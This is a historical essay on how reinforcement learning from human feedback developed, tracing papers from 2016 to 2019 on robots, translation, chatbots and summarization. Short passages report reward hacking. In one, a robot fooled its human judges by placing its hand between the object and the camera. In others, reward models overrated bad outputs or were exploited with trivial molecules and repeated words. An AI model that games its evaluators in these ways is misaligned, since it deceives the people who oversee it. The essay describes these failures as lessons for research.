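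The researchers also trained agents on tasks with no existing reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. OpenAI reported that the backflip training took about 70 hours of simulated time. Its staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting jump was less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

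These results are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence about ordinary people's preferences. Each curve for human feedback came from a single run. The researchers judged the clips for the backflip and the other new behaviors, and one of them also judged two of the eight robotics tasks. The contractors who judged the rest worked from written guides, so they were mostly passing on a goal that somebody else had specified. For the one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right, with its height as a tiebreaker.

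OpenAI also described a failure that is now a standard example in AI safety. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging the clips into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this case by drawing thick lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. The same weakness is much harder to fix when the output is a long argument or a computer program, because a reader has no visual cue that it is wrong.

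### What was new

Christiano and colleagues claimed to have gone beyond Akrour and Wilson in scale. Akrour's group had worked with small tasks and with motions of four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that the value of a behavior was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The robots in the 2017 paper had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari policies received only the screen image as input. The new experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

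The more important claim was about cost. An Atari policy trained for 50 million time steps, or more than 900 hours of play, and the 5,500 comparisons contained about 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55%. In a longer version of the paper, the estimated cost of 5,000 comparisons is about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, and the cost of computing is about $25. Paying somebody the same wage to watch all 900 hours would cost more than $6,000. This was a direct answer to the people who had told Christiano that human evaluation was too expensive. Another laboratory would also have needed little money to do the same experiment.

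### Three other projects of 2017

At least three other groups published work on learning from human judgement in 2017. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced a method called COACH in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used comparisons to teach simulated cars in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues added neural networks to Knox and Stone's method in *Deep TAMER*.

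| Work | First public | What people judged | What the program learned | Deep networks | Knew the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacGlashan and colleagues | January | Single actions, live | A policy | No | No, it came later |
| Christiano and colleagues | June | Pairs of clips | A reward, then a policy | Yes | |
| Sadigh and colleagues | July | Pairs of trajectories | A reward | No | Probably not |
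| Warnell and colleagues | September | Recent actions, live | A predictor of approval | Yes | Yes |

MacGlashan and colleagues, at the company Cogitai and three American universities, wanted people who cannot program to be able to teach robots. They suspected that trainers judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. To test this, they asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by scoring each step from −50 to 50. On its last walk, the dog always took the same mediocre route. People who had seen the dog behave badly earlier gave the first step of that walk an average score of 9.8, while those who had already seen it take the mediocre route gave an average of −18.3.

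This is awkward for a program like TAMER, which treats approval as a fixed property of an action. COACH instead treats the trainer's signal as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the average value the current policy gets from that state, and the action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). An action worth 6 has an advantage of 2 when the policy averages 4. Once the policy averages 7, the same action has an advantage of −1, so a trainer may reasonably praise it early on and criticize it later. COACH uses this feedback to adjust the policy directly, without a reward model. One of the researchers taught a small wheeled robot five behaviors, such as following a pink ball, in less than two minutes each. The policy was linear and used hand-built image features, and the group left learned features to future work.

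Christiano and colleagues had a related difficulty. They found that people gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. In the longer version of their paper, they cited COACH and objected that it learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which made it infeasible for Atari games.

Sadigh and colleagues came closest in the form of the feedback. They wanted to learn how people think a car should behave around other cars, where it is difficult to give demonstrations or choose numerical scores. Their program showed a person two trajectories and asked which was better. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes the approach in more detail. The reward is a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and the chance of each answer follows the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The program keeps a large sample of weightings that are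 consistent with the answers so far, then constructs a question that will rule out as many of them as possible even if the person gives the less informative answer. If 80% of the weightings favor trajectory A, the answer "A" removes only about 20% of them, whereas a question that splits them evenly removes about half with either answer.

Sadigh presented this work at a conference a month after OpenAI's announcement. Since conference papers normally go through months of review, her group almost certainly finished the method without having seen the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues did not cite her either. The two groups seem to have discovered reward learning from pairwise comparisons independently, but both drew on an older literature, and there was a link between them. Sadigh's co-author Anca Dragan had written a 2016 paper with Stuart Russell on robots that learn what a person wants,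 and Christiano and colleagues described their own method as a special case of it. Safety was a motive for both groups, but they meant different things by it. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh was concerned with guarantees for machines such as semiautonomous cars and medical robots.

Deep TAMER was the first of the three to use deep networks. The group, from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas at Austin, included Peter Stone, who had developed the original TAMER. They chose the Atari game Bowling, in which leading algorithms scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training. The program had to learn from the screen within 15 minutes, so the group first used recorded play, without human feedback, to train a network to compress two screen images, or 51,200 numbers, into 100. A smaller network then learned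 to predict the trainer's approval from these 100 numbers. The program stored each of the roughly 1,000 feedback signals from a session and trained the smaller network on them repeatedly.

Nine people each trained a program, and six of the programs ended up playing better than their trainers. On average, the programs overtook the trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. The original TAMER, given the same images, learned nothing useful. The result is impressive, but it covers only one game, in which reinforcement learning does badly because points are rare. Like the original, Deep TAMER also picked the action with the highest predicted approval at each moment, so it did not combine its model of human judgement with reinforcement learning.

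Warnell and colleagues knew the 2017 paper and listed two differences from it. Their method, Deep TAMER, needed no simulator running in the background, and it learned from a few thousand time steps instead of about 10 million. They said that training on 10 million steps was possible only with "extremely powerful hardware", which was an exaggeration, since Christiano's group had rented a single machine with one graphics processor for about $25 a run. But the differences are real, and they follow from the aim of fast learning that Stone's group had pursued since 2009. Deep TAMER was a natural next step in that work, and nothing in its design seems to come from the 2017 paper.

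### Were deep networks coming anyway?

Researchers were applying deep networks to related methods at about this time. Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a "recent trend" of scaling up reward learning. In 2016, Chelsea Finn and colleagues had used deep networks to infer rewards from demonstrations, and Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had done something similar for imitation. Deep reinforcement learning had only recently become good enough at Atari games to make the experiment worth trying, and the simulators and algorithms were public. Lemley gave the disappearance of this kind of constraint as one reason for simultaneous invention. The older and newer groups also knew each other's work. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had helped El Asri learn rewards from scored dialogues, read drafts of the 2017 paper.

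Deep TAMER appeared only three months after the 2017 paper, so somebody would very probably have trained a deep network on live human feedback in 2017 or soon afterwards. It is less clear whether anyone else was about to combine comparisons, a deep reward model and reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep networks and the video game Minecraft, but it came two years later and still needed a trainer to watch the agent. Sadigh's line of work used hand-coded features for longer. Bıyık and Sadigh cited the 2017 paper and remarked that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions a person has to answer. As late as 2021, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* added a learned feature to a linear reward and left fully neural rewards to future work, warning that they might be "too data-hungry".

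That delay is imperfect evidence of what would have happened without the 2017 paper, since researchers have little reason to repeat a published experiment. The aims of these groups are probably better evidence. They wanted a machine to learn from one person in a few minutes or a few dozen questions, for which a small model or a live trainer was often better. Christiano wanted to know whether a limited amount of human judgement could direct a system through far more experience than anyone could watch. He also wanted to move on to language quickly. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with a small language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up.

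## Translation and chatbot research, 2016 to 2019

By the time Christiano and Radford put their language prototype aside in 2017, translation researchers had been training systems on scores for whole sentences for at least a year and a half. The researchers wanted cheaper data than the professional translations these systems normally learn from. A person who knows both languages can rate a translation much faster than they can write one, and websites such as Facebook and eBay were already inviting users to rate translations out of five stars.

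### Simulated ratings in Heidelberg and Maryland

Stefan Riezler's group at Heidelberg University set out its approach in January 2016 in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016). Urvoy worked at Orange, as did some of El Asri's group. The paper describes a hypothetical system that adapts to one user, who scores each translation it shows. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler sees what one arm paid out, but not what the other arms would have paid. Similarly, the system learns how good its own translation was, but not what a better one would have looked like.

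At first the group had no users. A program scored each translation by comparing it with a human reference that the system could not see. The score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many of the translation's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. Researchers usually regard a gain of one point as modest but worthwhile.

In April 2017, two months before the 2017 paper, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the method to neural networks. For a sentence x, their system draws a translation y according to the probabilities it currently assigns, receives a score r(y), and changes its parameters by

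γ × (r(y) − r̄) × ∇ log p(y|x)

Here ∇ log p(y|x) is the direction that makes y more probable, γ is the step size, and r̄ is the average score so far. If the average is 0.5, a translation that scores 0.6 becomes a little more probable, while one that scores 0.3 becomes less probable, with a multiplier twice as large. The researchers trained a French-to-English system on the proceedings of the European Parliament, then used only these scores to adapt it to news commentary, where it gained 4.08 BLEU points, and to TED talks, where it gained 5.89.

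The same paper has a version that learns from comparisons. The system produces two translations, one with a deliberately unlikely word in it, and is told which is better. The group had already introduced this option for older translation models in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016). The 2016 paper cites a survey of preference-based bandit learning by Róbert Busa-Fekete and Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the founders of preference-based reinforcement learning, so the idea, which did not come from OpenAI, may have come from that survey.

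In July 2017, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber of the University of Maryland called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. The phrase became the name of a method years later. The researchers did not cite the 2017 safety paper, which had appeared a month earlier.

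They thought that real people's ratings would be messier than BLEU scores, so they rounded the scores as a star rating does, made the simulated raters harsher or kinder, and added random noise. To choose a realistic amount of noise, they used 7,200 sentences that several people had rated from 0 to 100. The standard deviation was about 13 points for a translation with an average rating of 20 and about 33 for one with an average of 50, so a middling translation could easily get anything from 20 to 80.

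With undistorted scores, the German-to-English system improved by 2.82 points. Rounding the scores to six or more levels did not reduce the gain, and even yes-or-no scores gave a gain of at least one point. Adding as much noise as real raters produce cut the gain by about 30%. These results suggested that star ratings from users were good enough to learn from.

Companies had an interest in the answer. The German research foundation and Amazon's development center in Germany funded *Sparse Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization with an Application to Bandit Structured Prediction* (2018), a later paper on the same kind of problem.

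### The stars on eBay

Visitors to eBay's Spanish site could hover over a translated product title to see the English original and rate the translation. They had left about 148,000 ratings on 69,412 titles when Julia Kreutzer joined the company as an intern. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used the ratings for what they described as the first real-world test of these methods.

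The ratings were almost worthless. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and the correlation between their scores and the users' was −0.05. Users gave one title for a packet of bush beans an average of 1 star, while the experts gave it 4.66. Users may have been rating the product, the picture or their last purchase. But the experts hardly agreed with one another either, which suggests that product titles, most of them strings of keywords, are hard for anyone to rate.

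Before this training, the system scored 28.38 BLEU on product titles. It scored 28.19 after training on the star ratings, and the same after training on randomly reassigned ratings. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the ratings and used it to score translations that nobody had rated. The translation system's predicted reward rose, but BLEU barely moved and the translations needed more correction, because the network greatly overrated translations with serious mistakes. Later researchers saw the same problem with much larger reward models.

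Treating the titles that eBay's own system had translated as if they were correct translations did help. Ordinary supervised training on them raised BLEU to 31.98, and adding reinforcement learning, with a reward for resembling those translations, raised it to 34.47. With this combined method, using only the five-star titles gave 34.35 and using a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. The difference was not statistically significant, so the system was benefiting from seeing product titles, whatever their ratings.

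The researchers had more success with clicks. When a customer typed a Spanish query and clicked on a result, the researchers rewarded the words in the translated title that matched the query. For instance, a customer looking for a bicycle lock had typed "candado", but the title used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. Training with this reward raised the score for matching customers' queries to 68%, from about 63% for systems trained on the same titles without it. BLEU hardly changed. The system learned from the clicks which words customers use, which is useful to a shop but much narrower than translation quality.

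### Ratings against pairs

The eBay result could mean that people cannot rate translations reliably, or only that customers do not make the effort. To find out, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They also tested whether comparisons are better than ratings, as many researchers assumed.

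They chose 400 sentences from TED talks for which two systems had produced translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen others saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice, to check whether each student judged them the same way both times.

| | Five-point ratings | Pairs |
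|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 14 |
| Agreement between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for strictness | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Students' average agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Gain in BLEU from reinforcement learning | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. By this measure, ratings and pairwise comparisons were about equally reliable. Students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when they compared pairs, but there were so few students that the difference could be chance. The researchers could correct ratings for strict and lenient students by subtracting each student's average and dividing by the spread of their scores. Sugiyama's group had turned ratings into pairs to get rid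 of the same problem. Pairs lose some information, however, because "no preference" can mean that both translations are excellent or that both are terrible.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. One learned to predict the adjusted rating by minimizing squared error. The other learned from the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the researchers said they were following the 2017 paper in this. Because 800 translations are very few for a neural network, they added 90,000 other translations with automatic scores and drew about 80% of the training batches from these. The table gives each model's correlation with an automatic measure of how few corrections a translation needs.

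In the last step, the researchers trained the translation system against each reward model with reinforcement learning, using five sampled translations of each sentence. They made the sampling less random than usual to keep the system from producing text unlike anything the reward model had seen. A KL penalty addresses the same problem more directly.

The system started at 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Training directly on the students' ratings raised its score to 27.5. Training on a reward model built from those ratings raised it to 28.1, and training on one built from pairs raised it to 27.8. The reward model helped because it could score any number of new translations. But these results were far below the 32.5 that the system reached with unlimited automatic scores, and supervised training on real translations of TED talks could add about 7 points to the starting score.

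This work applied RLHF to text, using feedback from real people, more than a year before OpenAI published anything similar. The evidence for the gain is decent but limited. No people judged whether the final translations were better, and most of the reward models' training data was scored automatically, so the students' ratings can't account for all of the gain. A 0.3-point difference between ratings and pairs, based on 30 students, is also too little evidence to show which is better in general.

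Kreutzer's group knew the 2017 paper and took a formula from it, so the study fails the strictest test of independence. But it belonged to a research program that had started by January 2016 and had used comparisons since that year. The eBay study had already trained a network to predict human ratings without citing the 2017 paper. The borrowed formula was a way to fit a neural reward model to pairwise comparisons, and it worked less well than the regression on ratings. Without the 2017 paper, the students would very probably have rated the same translations, and the main result would have been much the same.

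### The KL penalty, from melodies to chatbots

Another part of the later method came from research on generating music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, November 2016) described a way to improve a neural network that composes melodies. The network had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes were in stretches that repeated one note too often. Natasha Jaques, who was at Google Brain and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to correct this by rewarding the network for following the rules of music theory.

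The rules contain far less information about music than the songs do. When the researchers trained the network on the rules alone, it lost what it had learned from the songs. The original network gave the retrained network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, no better than picking at random from the 38 options. Earlier work on text had also used pretraining only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning could then overwrite.

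Jaques and colleagues found their solution in KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system maximizes its reward while staying close to some prior policy. One earlier algorithm used the policy's own previous version as the prior, and another treated all actions as equally likely. Jaques's group used a frozen copy of the pretrained network. The new network then maximizes

average of r(y)/c − KL(π, π_ref)

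where r(y) is the reward for melody y, π is the new network, π_ref is the frozen copy, and c sets how much the reward counts. Multiplied by c, this is the average penalized reward of modern RLHF, with c in the place of τ. The policy that maximizes it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/c) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With c = 0.5, the value the researchers preferred for melodies, a reward that is higher by 1 makes a melody e², or 7.4, times as probable as another that the original network considered equally likely. A melody that the original network would never play keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. The penalty thus restricts training to choosing among things the pretrained network might have produced anyway.

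The two best versions almost eliminated the excessive repetition, and listeners on Mechanical Turk preferred their melodies to the original network's. But the listeners only judged the finished melodies, and the reward came entirely from hand-written rules. In a second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, the network learned to earn high scores with trivially simple molecules or long chains of carbon atoms despite the penalty, and the researchers had to add score deductions to stop it.

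Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 exchanges with users. They then trained new chatbots on this fixed collection, without letting them talk to anyone until training was over. They wanted to test a chatbot before the public met it, and mentioned the one Microsoft had deleted in 2016 after it picked up abusive language within a day.

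Learning from a fixed collection is difficult because the algorithm tends to overestimate the value of sentences it has little data on, and it cannot try them out to discover the mistake. The KL term counters this word by word. For each word a, the chatbot receives

r/c + log π_ref(a) − log π(a)

The second term favors words that the pretrained model finds plausible. The third favors variety because it is small when the chatbot is nearly certain of its next word. Suppose the pretrained model gives a word a probability of 0.1. If the chatbot raises this to 0.2, the two terms sum to −0.69. If the chatbot lowers it to 0.05, they sum to +0.69, which pushes the probability back up.

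The researchers rewarded the chatbots when users typed positive words, cheered up, wrote a lot, stayed for a long conversation or typed "haha", and also when the chatbot asked questions or stayed close to what the user had said. Ninety Mechanical Turk workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The chatbots with a KL penalty had totals of 14.0 to 14.7, while the best one without it had 11.9. Without the penalty, a chatbot typically asked a question in every turn and used all 30 words it was allowed, with sentences like "where did you say to me?" Chatbots with the penalty became polite and cheerful.

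In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues reported that the trained chatbots drew warmer reactions from users but did not get better quality ratings than the pretrained model they had started from. The penalty had kept reinforcement learning from ruining the chatbots. The researchers blamed the lack of improvement on the reward, since a good conversation involves more than making the user cheerful.

They also argued that learning from explicit judgements "does not scale", citing the 2017 paper as an example of people pressing buttons to give feedback. As evidence, they trained one chatbot on users' upvotes and downvotes and another on the sentiment of users' replies. The first got a total rating of 13.0 and the second 15.4, with overlapping margins of error. But voting was optional and most users ignored it, whereas Christiano's contractors were hired to compare clips. The experiment shows that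 volunteers give too few votes, but it doesn't test whether a company can pay for enough comparisons.

Jaques therefore knew the 2017 paper by 2019 and had decided against its approach. The penalty predates the 2017 paper by seven months and did not draw on it. In September 2019, OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues) adopted the penalty and credited both of Jaques's papers.

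### Chatbots at Amazon and Facebook

Two other groups trained chatbots on human judgements in 2019 without reinforcement learning, and neither cited the 2017 paper. *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) used conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. The researchers wanted to stop chatbots from giving safe but empty replies such as "Maybe, I don't know". Annotators read about 15,000 conversations and answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply, for example whether it was interesting. The researchers then trained a network to predict these answers.

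The researchers used these predictions to choose among 15 candidate replies and to fine-tune the chatbot. Ordinary training methods cannot trace the effect of small parameter changes through the choice of a single word, so the researchers gave the evaluating network a weighted average of all possible words instead. With both techniques, people's ratings for engagement rose from 1.80 to 2.31 out of 5, and those for coherence from 2.34 to 2.55. Amazon's team had therefore fine-tuned a chatbot on a learned reward without using PPO or comparisons.

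*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) continued Facebook's work on written feedback. The chatbot estimated from a user's replies whether the user was satisfied. If so, it treated the user's messages as new examples to imitate. If not, it apologized, asked what it should have said, and learned to predict the answer. A model trained on 20,000 messages between people picked the right reply from 20 options 30.3% of the time, and adding 120,000 examples from its own conversations raised this to 39.7%. When the model started with 131,000 messages between people, its accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

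### Why no general assistant came of this work

The models in this research were too weak, and a KL penalty cannot make up for a poor pretrained model. Even the best chatbot in Jaques's main comparison had a quality rating of 2.6 out of 7. Hancock's chatbot used networks of one or two layers and could only select its replies from 127,712 stored messages. Kreutzer's system could only translate. By contrast, the language model that OpenAI fine-tuned in 2019 had 774 million parameters and was trained on a large collection of web pages.

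Lack of data is a weaker explanation. Kreutzer had only 800 translations, but eBay had 148,000 ratings, and Hancock had 60,000 written corrections, as many as the comparisons OpenAI collected for its summaries. The eBay ratings failed because customers had no instructions and no reason to be careful. Paying and instructing people would have helped, but most of these groups wanted feedback that users already leave for free, so they turned to star ratings, clicks and laughter rather than large sets of careful comparisons.

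They also had no reason to build something general. The Heidelberg group wanted to adapt a translation system to a new subject or a particular user, eBay wanted customers to find products, and Amazon wanted livelier replies. By the end of 2018, a reward model for text, reinforcement learning on it, the KL penalty and strong pretrained language models had all been published, but these groups did not combine them. Hancock's group cited OpenAI's first GPT model but trained a small network of its own. Jaques's group considered the transformer, the type of network behind GPT, but chose an older design because it wanted to study rewards for whole conversations as well as for single replies.

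## Two summarization papers of September 2019

On September 3, 2019, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany and Bar-Ilan University in Israel posted a paper about programs that summarize news articles. They trained a network to predict how people would rate a summary, then used reinforcement learning to train the programs to write summaries with high predicted ratings. Fifteen days later, OpenAI posted its first paper on fine-tuning language models with human preferences. It followed the same two steps and used the same collection of news articles for one of its tasks. In it, Ziegler and colleagues called the earlier paper "concurrent work".

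These two papers are the closest documented case of two groups independently discovering RLHF for text at about the same time. But the groups started from different problems, and only OpenAI went on to build a general method.

### The trouble with ROUGE

Summarization researchers already had an automatic reward in ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "The plane is stuck in China". The sentence "The plane is not stuck in China" contains all six of its words and gets a very high score. "Bad weather has grounded the aircraft" scores much lower because it shares only "the". Even so, many researchers used reinforcement learning to maximize ROUGE and reported record scores.

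Böhm, Gao and colleagues argued in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) that using ROUGE scores as the reward trained summarization systems toward the wrong goal. ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly reliably because the scores are averaged over many articles. But reinforcement learning requires judging which of several summaries of the same article is better, and ROUGE does that poorly.

They tested this on ratings that another group had published in 2018. The data covered 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles, with four machine-written summaries and the human reference for each article. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary from −1 to 1. The version of ROUGE that counts single words had a rank correlation of 0.290 with these ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Böhm and colleagues also counted a summary as good if it averaged at least 0.5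 and ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE picked as good met this standard, and none of the twelve automatic scores they tried reached 50%.

### Earlier work in Darmstadt

Iryna Gurevych's group in Darmstadt had been working on this problem for more than a year. In *Objective Function Learning to Match Human Judgements for Optimization-Based Summarization* (2018), Peyrard and Gurevych fitted a scoring function to human assessments of summaries from two research competitions. The score was a weighted sum of simple features, such as how much the summary repeated itself. They then used a genetic algorithm, which recombines the best candidates in a pool over many rounds, to search for the summary with the highest score.

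The learned scores agreed fairly well with people's judgements of existing summaries, but Peyrard and Gurevych found that they "behave badly under optimization". The search reached kinds of summaries that nobody had rated, and the function sometimes gave bad ones high scores. To prevent this, the researchers generated 100 extra summaries per topic for each feature, covering its whole range of values, and scored them with ROUGE. They trained another function on these and added it to the ones trained on human judgements. On one of the two competition datasets, people gave summaries from the two functions trained only on human judgements average ratings of 3.65 and 3.78. Summaries from the combined function averaged 4.09, slightly above the best earlier system's 4.03.

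RLHF addresses the same problem with a KL penalty, which keeps the search away from unfamiliar text. Peyrard and Gurevych instead gave their scoring function rough data about such text. They did not cite the 2017 paper.

Pairwise comparisons came into the group's work with Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*. They started from the Heidelberg translation group's method for learning from pairs, which needed hundreds of thousands of comparisons even from a simulated user who never made mistakes. One reason was that it used each comparison for a single update and then discarded it. APRIL keeps the comparisons and works in two steps:

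1. A user compares pairs of summaries of the same set of articles, and a Bradley–Terry model learns to rank all possible summaries from the answers.
2. A reinforcement learning program builds a summary sentence by sentence. Its reward is the summary's position in the ranking, or the share of other summaries that it beats.

The program can then practice for thousands of rounds after a handful of human answers. With 10 simulated comparisons, APRIL did about as well as, or better than, the Heidelberg method with 100. Seven people read summaries of three topics from both systems, and all of them preferred APRIL's every time. But these summaries still came from simulated feedback, and the simulated user judged them by ROUGE.

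The group tested the method with real feedback the next year. In *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) asked seven people to make ten comparisons on each of three topics. The participants then chose between the resulting summary and one made without their feedback, and they preferred the one based on their feedback in 15 of 21 cases. This is encouraging, but with so few people it could be luck.

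Gao and colleagues wanted to tailor summaries to individual readers. They pointed out that someone who has studied the Kennedy assassination for years needs different information from someone who has never heard of Lee Harvey Oswald, so they thought a single model for all users would suit hardly anyone. OpenAI soon did the opposite, fitting one reward model to many people's choices.

*Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and colleagues, July 2019) brought the group closer to OpenAI's approach by training one reward function on many sets of articles and then using it on new ones. The reward was a linear model trained to reproduce ROUGE rankings, so it did not yet learn from people. The paper also proved that if the learned ranking misplaces no summary by more than ε positions, and reinforcement learning gets within δ positions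 of the best average rank it could reach, the result is at most ε + δ positions below the true optimum. The bound is reassuring only if the ranking error is small for every possible summary, including the strange ones that Peyrard and Gurevych's search had found.

### A reward from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm and colleagues replaced ROUGE with human ratings as the training data. Their reward model takes an article and a summary and outputs a number. They tried training it to predict the average rating directly, and they also tried turning the ratings into pairs, ten for each article, and applying the Bradley–Terry formula, as OpenAI did.

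The best model used BERT, a Google language model designed for analyzing text rather than writing it. BERT turned the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small network learned to compute the reward from them. Trained on pairs, this model had a correlation of 0.505 with human ratings of summaries it had not seen. Training on ratings gave 0.487, so the choice of loss made little difference. The pretrained model mattered much more, because the same pairwise training with an older kind of network gave only 0.318. Google had released BERT less than a year earlier, which probably helps explain why the result didn't come before 2019.

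The researchers then used the learned reward to train two summarizers. One selects sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3, and the ratings averaged 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two systems trained on ROUGE. The other summarizer selects sentences and then rewords them. Three people rated 20 of its summaries, and the average rose from 1.75 with the ROUGE reward to 2.20 with the learned one. The learned-reward version got the higher rating for 75% of the articles and the lower one for 15%. The summarizer's ROUGE score fell from 40.9 to 39.2 with the learned reward, as one would expect if ROUGE and human judgement differ.

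The samples are small, but both differences are statistically significant, so the improvement is probably real. The learned reward may not account for all of it, though. The researchers gave the sentence selector a small, hand-tuned bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences of an article. They also made the rewording system stop at 1.2 times the length of the reference, so it still needed references to set that limit.

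In both systems, reinforcement learning trained only the part that selects sentences. A separate network, which had learned from ordinary examples, reworded them. A program that can only choose among a journalist's sentences can't drift into nonsense, so it doesn't need a KL penalty, but it also can't learn to write better. One report said that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was late. The rewording network wrote that Mayweather had made the promise. The reward could do little about this error because it wasn't used to train that network.

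### OpenAI's route to language

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that he planned to finish a version of the 2017 method for language models in the first half of 2018. His unsuccessful prototype with Radford had used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right domain, and started a larger team in 2018. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the language model the team would use.

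The team worked on summaries mainly for the sake of safety research. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the aim as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Irving wanted AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, and Christiano wanted to give human judges AI assistants; both ideas require language. The company also hoped that a learned reward could represent rules such as "don't lie", which no automatic score measures.

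Ziegler and colleagues used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Paid workers at the company Scale AI saw the start of a text with four possible continuations and picked the best. Showing four at once saves time, since the worker has to read the start only once. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2, and its loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options with scores r_1 to r_4:

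P(worker picks option b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

If one option scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.2, the formula gives the best one a 48% chance of being chosen. The team had first asked workers for ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped this, partly because the workers' standards shifted as the model improved. The team then used PPO to train a second copy of GPT-2 on two million samples, with a KL penalty taken from Jaques's work. Without the penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text produced strings of words like "easily easily easily!"

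The method worked very well on style. After training on 5,000 choices by workers who looked for positive and happy text, the new model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. For vivid description the figure was 86%, and using 20,000 choices made almost no difference. The team also trained a model on the judgements of a program that had learned to recognize positive product reviews. This automatic reward was a poor substitute for human choices, even for something as simple as cheerfulness, since people preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

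### The model that learned to copy

Summarization took 60,000 choices per model and went less well. The team used CNN and Daily Mail articles and posts from the website Reddit whose writers had added their own summaries under the label "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Workers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. These figures overstated how well the model could summarize. It mostly copied whole sentences, and workers liked the summaries even better when a program just copied the first three sentences.

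| Training of GPT-2 | New sentences, news | Accurate summaries, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate summaries, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 92% | 6 of 30 | 96% | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84% | 19 of 30 | 97% | 8 of 30 |
| Human preferences | 3% | 29 of 30 | 29% | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human preferences | 70% | 20 of 30 | 94% | 11 of 30 |

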